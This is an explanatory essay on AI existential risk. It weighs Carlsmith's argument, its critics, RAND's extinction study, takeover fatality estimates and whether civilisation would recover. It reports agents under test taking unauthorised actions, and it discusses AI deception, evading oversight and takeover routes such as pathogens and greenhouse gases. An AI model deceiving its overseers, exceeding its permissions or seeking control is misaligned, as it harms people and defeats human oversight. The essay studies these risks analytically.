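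The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is useful but doubt that it will spread quickly. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building products with it and changing how organisations work are separate processes, and that the last usually takes decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals, banks and power companies are slower still, since mistakes there are expensive and often illegal. Amadori and colleagues call views like this the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many human tasks but does not overturn the existing order. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden changes across a whole economy, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which can give a new system access to their own research as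 soon as it works.

### Would people lose control of them?

Carlsmith gave the third premise one of his two lowest figures. He expected that making a system completely safe would be very hard, but thought making one safe enough for the situations it would face might not be. Developers could train strongly against any visible power-seeking, test systems before release, limit their abilities and monitor them afterwards. They would also have good reasons not to sell a system they could not control.

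Deception is the main reason this might fail. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches Carlsmith's premises to the evidence each would need, includes a precondition called situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is still in training. Such a system could attempt a treacherous turn after release. Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific behaviour, because the system would need to have goals that extended beyond the test, benefit from release and escape detection by people looking for exactly this. He also noted that companies can release an unsafe system without being deceived, because they overestimate their control over it or because a competitor is about to release one.

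Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the protection outside the model. Banks guard against dishonest employees by limiting what each person can do, keeping records and requiring a second signature. Engineers can similarly restrict an AI system's permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, none of which requires people to be more intelligent than the system. This is a strong objection because it does not depend on solving the problem of goals. However, the protection works only if people keep the restrictions in place when removing them would save money, and if the restrictions hold against a system that looks for ways round them.

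In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations' systems. These incidents are direct evidence that capable agents can act against their developers' wishes and that the restrictions around them can fail, which bears on the third and fourth premises. They are much weaker evidence of a lasting drive for power, since an agent can exceed its permissions just to finish its task.

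The fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures first, which he called warning shots, and thought governments and companies would have strong reasons to respond. He still gave the premise a 65% probability because, by this stage in the argument, many organisations have access to tempting but unsafe systems. He expected the least careful to use them and put pressure on the rest to follow.

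That damage falls far short of the disempowerment in the fifth premise. One estimate Carlsmith cites put the cost of Covid-19 in the United States alone at about $16 trillion, 16 times his threshold, and the pandemic did not come close to disempowering humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A brilliant adviser without money, staff or authority has little power, and people decide how much of each to give a machine. A system's plans also have to work in a physical world of factories, armies and suspicious officials.

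Researchers sometimes answer by pointing to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. People also have a great deal of control over how they build AI, while chimpanzees had none over how humans evolved. His own, more modest case for the fifth premise is that if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then training, testing and regulation have all failed, and the world may not regain control in time. He gave the premise a 40% probability.

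The sixth premise is mostly a moral judgement. Carlsmith thinks humans might one day be right to share power with AI systems, particularly if those systems are conscious, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. He put a 5% chance on an accidental loss of control not being a catastrophe.

None of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 measures the chance of extinction. AI systems are completing longer tasks and doing a larger share of AI research, which shows that their capability is growing. The unauthorised actions show that some safeguards failed. An existential outcome would also require people to fail to regain control at a later stage. The world has never reached that stage, so there is no record of how often people succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between capability and control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. METR's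 figures are a partial measure of C_AI. A forecast also needs a measure of C_control, and a forecast of extinction has to identify a physical means of killing people everywhere.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject Carlsmith's kind of answer. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its thesis. "It" is a superintelligence, which they define, according to a review in Lawfare, as an AI smarter than humanity collectively. They do not worry about today's systems and say little about when a superintelligence might arrive. They want to suspend all efforts to build one.

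Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Their book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, describes modern systems as "grown, not crafted". Developers run an automatic procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly makes tiny changes to a vast set of numbers so that the system's outputs score better. They understand the procedure but don't understand the resulting system in any detail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the goals of such a system will be only loosely related to its training. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to eat what helped them survive and reproduce, but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy.

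Like the machine in Bostrom's paperclip story, a superintelligence would have a use for the matter and energy that people depend on, and it would also have reason to stop them from building a rival. Ord's point about trial and error also applies, because engineers can practise on weaker systems, but the first real test comes when a system is strong enough to overpower people.

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith is about his third, fourth and fifth premises. His 5% includes the possibility that nobody builds such a system, whereas their claim is about what happens if someone does. Allowing for that raises his original figure to only about 10%. He was also considering systems that might be much weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think making a superintelligence safe with present methods is so unlikely that the remaining steps hardly matter.

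They also disagree about whether catastrophe or safety depends on a long chain of conditions. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this treats safety as the default, and suggests asking instead how humanity reaches a condition in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It notes that Soares has a similar complaint. To reach safety, developers might need to give the system acceptable goals, confirm that they had done so, keep those goals stable as the system changed and prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 6%.

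The reversal is useful but not decisive, because some failures on the second list are recoverable, just as some steps on the first may not happen. The comparison with evolution is also limited, because developers can test systems for unwanted goals, alter them and try again, which evolution did not do. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires those repairs to fail almost every time once a system becomes superintelligent. Since they exclude all present systems from their worry, it is hard to think of an observation today that would show whether they are right.

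Yudkowsky has a separate objection to p(doom) as a number. In remarks reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says that a useful estimate would depend on what people do, that people with the same number can have very different ideas of how the disaster happens, and that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully. He would rather ask which policy would be just sufficient to prevent extinction. A commenter in the same discussion replies that this question is also unclear, because "prevent" might mean lowering the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. The commenter adds that anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover needs rough probabilities for different situations, such as the leading company being three years ahead of its rivals.

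*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares claim everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, without claiming that every reader should be more than 90% sure of this. That is a fair reading of the book's title, but a government deciding whether to ban a technology has to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

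### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this better and more cheaply, people may still vote and shop, but their choices will have much less influence on governments and companies.

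The economy is their clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by producing things for other people, and spend it on what they want. A company that replaces its staff with AI lowers its costs, so its rivals have to do the same. Young people then have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, which makes the next replacement easier. Eventually, income that once went to workers goes to the owners of AI systems, or in effect to the systems themselves, and the economy produces less and less of what ordinary people would have bought.

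Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two versions of this future. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while nearly all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for resources until many cannot afford basic necessities, which is close to Moravec's forecast.

People might not be able to rely on politics to protect them either. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies that pay those taxes have the money and the motive to influence laws and public opinion. Past oppressive governments depended on human soldiers, officials and workers, which limited what they could do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this limit. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, since the owners are under pressure to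 replace people with AI.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she separates "decisive" risks, in which one overwhelming event decides humanity's fate, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. The harms in her main scenario include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Suppose that years of convincing fakes have taught people to distrust every official announcement. A cyberattack then shuts down the banks, and nobody believes the government's instructions. Society could have survived either harm alone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* the economy may be booming, but Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, so she has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

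Safety tests on individual models are of limited use against either route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent or event causes the harm, and that much of the protection would have to come later, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe people as if they would hardly resist, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also push back through strikes, elections, boycotts and bans, which have often changed the course of technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect people to keep a role, because they think more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues did consider why people would not simply notice and stop. They argue that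 a country or company that holds back will lose ground to those that do not, and that growing economic power can buy political support for further replacement.

Resistance has the best chance of succeeding early, because workers can strike and voters can tax AI companies while the economy still needs human labour. At that stage, however, the loss is small and many people may not yet see a reason to resist. Jedlička does not assume that resistance would be peaceful. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

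## Could an AI actually kill every human being?

No existing AI system could kill every human being, and researchers disagree about whether a future one could. The main difficulty is that it would have to leave no survivors. In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible. Critics replied that the researchers had started from the wrong scenario, because an AI that already controlled the world could take as long as it needed.

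### Why killing almost everyone is not enough

To end the species, a catastrophe would have to reach people in every kind of place, including those far from any city. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that people would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time. He calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined.

A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Each extra nine in the death rate would divide the number of survivors by ten. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the RAND study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

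| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999999% | Fewer than one |

These totals don't show where the survivors would be. They would probably be concentrated in places the disaster had not reached, which would give them a better chance than if deaths were spread evenly. An even spread would leave a city of a million people with 100 survivors, who might struggle to feed themselves or find anyone else.

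How many people a disease reaches can matter more than how deadly it is. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of those it infected but 5% of humanity never caught it, about 760,000 people would survive infection and 400 million would avoid it altogether. A deadlier pathogen would hardly change the number of survivors. Past epidemics have also fallen short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, whose descendants are alive today. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

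### RAND's search for a way

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". Vermeer admits that the team began as sceptics. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

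The RAND researchers first examined **nuclear war**. An AI might contribute to one if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it gained control without permission. According to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Vermeer explains that even if all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads exploded, they could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and that they would produce less smoke than the ash from the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

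That finding is about existing weapons. At a 2024 panel reported by The Debrief, another RAND researcher, Edward Geist, agreed that today's arsenals probably could not cause extinction, but added that a country could apparently build one that might, if it really wanted to.

The team was less reassuring about **engineered pathogens**. It could not determine whether they were a likely route to extinction, but it could not rule them out. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, so the main obstacle would be reaching everyone. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the threat, and an AI would have to find a way to kill them too.

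The third scenario was **malicious geoengineering**, a deliberate attempt to make the climate uninhabitable. The study argues that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic produced each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but acknowledges that AI's role in it is unclear.

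People could in principle follow the study's clearest route to extinction without AI. They would have to hide both a huge industrial operation and its effects on the atmosphere from governments. The study shows that extinction is physically possible, but gives much less evidence that AI would make this route easier.

The result also depends heavily on the word "conclusively". If a scenario might work but nobody can confirm it, as with pathogens, the hypothesis still stands. This is a reasonable way to test a claim, but it puts the burden of proof on people who think AI could cause extinction. The same findings do not prove that AI could not do so.

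In all three scenarios, Vermeer and his colleagues concluded, an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The researchers concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. Vermeer still thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The researchers also recognised that an attacker might combine methods, and that a much smaller human population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Judging each method by whether it could kill everyone on its own leaves out both possibilities.

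The need for an extinction objective is the most questionable item on the list. It makes sense for these three scenarios, which involve too many deliberate steps to happen by accident. But an indifferent AI, like the one in Bostrom's paperclip story, would not need one. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that such an AI could cause extinction by, for example, changing the environment on a large scale, and considers losing control of a superhuman AI the scenario most directly linked to extinction.

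People have wiped out other species in a similar way, often by taking over their habitat without wishing them harm, so ecology may be useful for studying this danger. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Moon, who worked on the extinction study, also co-wrote this paper.

### An adversary that looks for survivors

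An intelligent adversary could look for survivors and change its methods to reach them, which an asteroid or a virus cannot do. A virus can mutate, but it cannot work out that a village has closed its road and plan another way in. The people who survive an asteroid or a virus are often those it could not reach, so more of the same may do them little harm.

An adversary would not need to kill everyone at once. If each attack killed 99% of the people still alive, the population would fall from 8 billion to 80 million, then to 800,000, 8,000 and 80, and the fifth attack would leave fewer than one. But this calculation makes extinction look easier than it would be, because the last survivors would be the hardest to find and could learn from the earlier attacks.

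Humans have deliberately pursued the smallpox virus in this way. Health workers traced the remaining cases and vaccinated the people around them until the virus had nobody left to infect. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The campaign needed vaccine factories, transport, cooperation between governments and many workers. Smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated, and the campaign against polio, which began in 1988, has not finished. Eliminating the last few cases can be extremely difficult even for a very capable pursuer, and people, unlike a virus, can plan their escape.

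An AI that pursued people would need its own workers, factories and transport. People now provide nearly all of these, and they also supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that keep data centres running. The RAND researchers expected that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that killed its maintainers too early would therefore stop working before it reached the isolated survivors.

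Even with armed drones, an AI could not keep running without people unless it also had robots that could run power stations, repair other robots and make new computer chips, along with the mines, refineries and chip factories that supply the parts. Until it had them, it would have a strong practical reason to keep at least some people alive. An industry that needed no human workers would also be hard to hide, so people would have some chance of noticing it in time to act.

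### What if the AI is already in control?

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom take power by killing everyone. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.013% of the population. An AI might likewise take control by showing enough strength, and could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, "by any means and over any timespan".

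Rotterdam is a selective example of how to take control. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb other cities, so the bombing was only the end of a military campaign. An AI would need an equivalent of that army. The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender does. Once the Germans controlled the country's police, railways and population records, they and their collaborators deported and murdered about 100,000 of its 140,000 Jews. Foreign armies ended the occupation after five years, but there would be none to intervene if an AI controlled the whole world.

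The Observatory adds that an AI might meet little resistance if it could manipulate what people believed, and that it could hire people to do its work. It therefore thinks RAND exaggerates the need for capable robots. This is a good argument about the early stages of a takeover, but it is less convincing about the last stage of an extinction, because the hired workers would also have to die and the AI would then have to manage without them.

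Unlimited time could help the AI with this problem, because if it were securely in control, it could have people spend decades building the mines, factories and robots that would eventually replace them. It would not need to be self-sufficient before it took over, whereas in RAND's scenarios it would. But it would have to stay in control throughout those decades, and rulers who seemed secure have often fallen.

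The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods. It compares the exercise to predicting the plans of a mind far more intelligent than one's own. A commenter on the reply answered that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, that even a rogue AI would have limited tools, and that the Observatory should offer a concrete counterexample. Failing to find a way to cause extinction with three methods does not prove that no way exists, but the claim that an AI "would think of something" cannot be tested. The Observatory accepts that the answer depends on which scenarios people find plausible.

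Much of the disagreement disappears if the probability of extinction through AI is split in two:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction if there is a takeover) + P(extinction without a takeover)

RAND's study mainly concerns the last term. In its scenarios, governments can still monitor the atmosphere and communities can still isolate themselves. The Observatory considers the chance of extinction after a takeover, when people may have lost the ability to do either. Both could be right, since an AI might find it almost impossible to exterminate people who were still defending themselves, but much easier once they had surrendered.

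The exchange gives good reason to doubt that an AI could suddenly kill everyone with one of the three methods RAND studied. It provides little evidence about how likely a takeover is, which matters more if the Observatory is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To cause one, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

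RAND researchers have also studied what might happen as people lose control of AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) described four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A month later, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered an AI that had spread around the world and could run without human maintenance. He examined three possible responses: an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to hunt down the rogue system.

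Vermeer found that none of the three was likely to be reliable. The pulse and the shutdown would also do great harm to the people they were meant to protect. He considered only technical measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone, so he left out local steps such as cutting power to particular data centres. The paper still supports part of the Observatory's case, because Vermeer, who doubts that AI could easily kill everyone, also doubts that people could easily stop a rogue AI once it had spread that far.

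### Would a takeover leave anyone alive?

An AI in control of the world might have no reason to kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years if misaligned AIs took over. He expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time. These are guesses, and he describes his notes as "pretty low-effort".

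Greenblatt divides the risk of extinction by cause. He gives about 15% to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, 5% to killing that helps the AIs gain or keep power, and 4% to AIs that actively want people dead. These total 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

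He doesn't put industrial expansion any higher because such powerful AIs could keep people alive with very little effort. He estimates that doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually obtain, including those in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, but it might also fail to because it was impatient, was racing against other AIs, or never got round to such a minor priority. It could also keep people alive in a shelter while destroying the rest of the biosphere.

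Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the figure at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who knew how to make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. The gap shows how little evidence there is to constrain these estimates.

Another critic, Levin, doubts in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would die as bystanders. He argues that they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly, so he expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, with less chance of an outcome in between. In an earlier exercise, *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) compared an AI takeover with sets of events it might resemble. He found that the expected degree of AI control over the world was well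 above the odds of human extinction, though he described the work as rough and dependent on subjective judgements.

These arguments make it important to distinguish takeover from extinction. Someone who gave a takeover a 10% chance, and accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, would put the chance of extinction by this route at 2.5%. The other 7.5% is the chance of a takeover that some people survive, though perhaps permanently disempowered.

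A weaker AI would not necessarily kill fewer people. Redwood Research points out in its notes that an AI with only a small advantage might have more reason to kill on a large scale, because people might still defeat it. Failed takeovers could also cause many deaths. An AI that couldn't rule the world or find every survivor might therefore still destroy the power grids, farms and hospitals those survivors depended on.

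## If civilisation collapsed, would it recover?

Civilisation would probably recover, although each stage of recovery is harder to predict than the one before. Even if a collapse killed most people, the survivors would probably not die out. Their descendants would probably return to farming and later to industry, though humanity may have needed some luck to industrialise the first time. Whether the new civilisation would be as good or as safe as today's is largely guesswork.

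A nuclear war or a pandemic could cause a civilisational reset, in which industrial society collapses and people rebuild from a lower level. An AI could also cause one if it wrecked farms and power grids but left some people alive.

### Would the survivors die out?

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, examined whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems failing together, along with its governments, for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes but did not estimate how likely any of them was.

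| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage | A pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | A nuclear war | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

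She guessed that extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the climate and infrastructure were undamaged.

Rodriguez called the study a first step and recorded how long she worked on each part. She spent five to ten hours on how people would manage without food, water and power systems after the mildest catastrophe, but only about an hour on whether 800,000 people could withstand droughts, storms and disease. Her judgement of the worst case is therefore based on much less research.

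In all three cases, she expects a "grace period" in which survivors live on what is left in shops, grain stores and fuel tanks while they learn to feed themselves. The fewer people survive, the longer the supplies last. In her study, she estimated that they would last billions of people for several months to a year. She was less optimistic in a later interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*), saying that if 50% of people died, supermarket food would last less than a week even with perfect rationing, and grain a week or two. If 99% died, the food could last for years, provided that the survivors ate the most perishable food first.

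Learning to live off the land can be very hard. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years. But the survivors of a collapse would include many people who already grow their own food, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming. Rodriguez also checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several groups of explorers had died without, and found almost all of it there, though using a technique when hungry is much harder than reading about it.

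Readers of the study disagreed about how bad even the mildest case, in which half of humanity dies, would be. Rodriguez doubted that civilisation would then collapse everywhere, but thought that if it did, fighting over supplies could reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. One commenter strongly disagreed, pointing out that half the population could run the better half of the farms and power stations. Another thought that workers would stay at home for fear of infection, industry would stop, and starving people might hunt edible animals to extinction. The two commenters' views could differ by billions of deaths, but neither predicted human extinction.

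### Eighty isolated groups

Rodriguez is optimistic about the worst case mainly because the survivors would be scattered. She estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes, could repopulate the Earth. Even a smaller group might manage it. She cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 isolated groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If what happens to one group has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them die out is:

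0.9^80 ≈ 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,600

Rodriguez rounds this to 1 in 5,000. She considers 90% the highest reasonable chance of dying out for a group of that size. If each group's chance were 99%, the chance of human extinction would rise to 45%. The result also depends on the number of groups. If the same people lived in eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all eight would be 0.8^8, or about 17%.

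The weak point is the assumption of independence. A flood in Chile would not hurt a group in Tasmania, but a long winter could hurt both. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared threats would make her figures too low, and a small change to the example shows how much too low they could be. Imagine that conditions after the catastrophe are equally likely to be mild or harsh. Each group has an 81% chance of dying out in mild conditions and a 99% chance in harsh ones, so its overall chance is still 90%. But the chance of extinction is now:

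½ × 0.81^80 + ½ × 0.99^80 ≈ 22%

That is about a thousand times the first answer, although no group is in more danger than before. Nearly all of the risk comes from the harsh conditions, which every group would face at the same time.

However, conditions would have to be harsh everywhere, and most catastrophes affect some regions more than others. In models of a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the northern hemisphere but by 5–10°C in the southern. People in New Zealand might still be able to fish, gather seaweed and grow potatoes. A catastrophe that left only one small region habitable would be more dangerous, because a single drought or epidemic could then affect every survivor.

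Very small groups would also need to find each other. If the survivors were spread evenly over the Earth's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Oceans, mountains and fear of disease would make this harder. Rodriguez thinks some bands would avoid strangers for years, but doubts that thousands of them would all do so for a generation.

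### How long would rebuilding take?

Farming looks like the easier step to repeat. People in several parts of the world took it up independently within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last glacial period ended and the climate became more stable. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution began only once, in 18th-century Britain, and one case isn't enough to tell how much luck was involved. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and scientific culture.

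In 2022 Rodriguez published a draft on this question written in 2019 and 2020. She marked it as outdated and warned that parts were probably "substantially wrong". In the draft, she assumed that if history ran again, industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming on average, or 90,000 years if Britain had been very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then estimated how much faster or slower the survivors of a collapse would industrialise.

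| What would be different the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her main assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. The largest factor, for institutions and values, is the one she calls "very speculative". Without it, her main range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

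Judging by history, survivors who fell all the way back to foraging might take about 5,000 years to rebuild a modern economy, which is within that longer range. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. In 2024 Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer compared long-run records from 23 regions and found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from low to high complexity. The change from a pre-industrial economy to a modern one then took about another 500. A reasonable range for the total is 3,400 to 8,500 years, but only if the climate is favourable and each step happens at all, and humans lived for roughly 200,000 years before any of them began farming.

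The population could recover much sooner. The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2.2% a year, which is enough to multiply a population by ten in roughly a century. At that rate, even 800,000 people would become 8 billion in a little over 400 years. At the slower rate Rodriguez gives for early farming societies, it would take about 960 years.

She used her recovery times to estimate the chance that people would rebuild before a natural disaster wiped them out. If the natural risk of extinction is 1 in 870,000 a year, a limit based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. If it is 1 in 14,000 a year, a much looser limit based only on *Homo sapiens*, the chance could be as low as 32% on her pessimistic assumption. The true natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. But both calculations assume that people always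 rebuild if they have enough time, which is the point in dispute.

### What could stop the rebuilding?

People can lose knowledge even with examples in front of them. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. According to Rodriguez, builders mostly lost the use of concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Small populations are especially vulnerable because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, whereas a large population will produce a few who are better and can pass on the improvement.

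Rodriguez replies that neither the islanders nor the Romans had millions of printed books. She counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. Survivors could also copy objects. Craftsmen took 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision metal screw, for example, but a survivor could take one from an old machine and use it to make more. Some skills, though, are hard to learn from books or objects. No single person knows how to run an entire power grid, because the knowledge is spread among many workers and manuals.

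Energy could be a more serious obstacle. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future*, and Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* summarises the argument, based on his chapter about collapse. Survivors might not be able to make solar panels at first, so they would need coal, but people today are quickly burning the coal that is easiest to reach. Without it, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise. The video gives this as an extra reason to close coal power stations soon, but still concludes that people would probably recover.

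Rodriguez is less worried about a first recovery, partly because some coal is still accessible. She points out that in 2018 a single open-pit mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. That coal would be of little use to survivors in New Zealand. Survivors could also burn charcoal, or connect old car alternators to water wheels, much as people in Bosnia did during the war of the 1990s. But she doubts that there would be enough resources for many recoveries, at least with technology like today's.

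Climate is the main reason she became more pessimistic after writing the draft. Greenhouse gases could make the world so hot that farming would be much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. People might survive a nuclear winter on stored food and fish, since it would last perhaps a decade, but no food store would outlast this kind of warming.

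Civilisation might also collapse again before it had fully recovered. According to the P2P Foundation, Luke Kemp argues in the book *How Worlds Collapse* that inequality and extractive hierarchies make societies fragile. If he is right, a society rebuilt with the same kind of hierarchy would be fragile too. David Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity may make fragility unavoidable. In an experiment that Rodriguez describes, people ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. Companies that could move spare power between cities were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten at once. Sharing power saved money on ordinary days but encouraged companies to keep smaller reserves, so a large shock could cut power to every city.

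Her estimates leave out a second catastrophe, which one commenter thought was a serious omission. Survivors might regain access to nuclear or biological weapons before they had restored treaties, a balance of power or a reliable chain of command. Some would want revenge for the first disaster. On this view, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a total one, because some groups would still have working weapons.

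### Would the new civilisation be as good?

People could rebuild their industry after a collapse and still live in a worse world. In a comment on A Happier World's post, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, said he considers extinction and unrecoverable collapse both unlikely, though he would not rule out either. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

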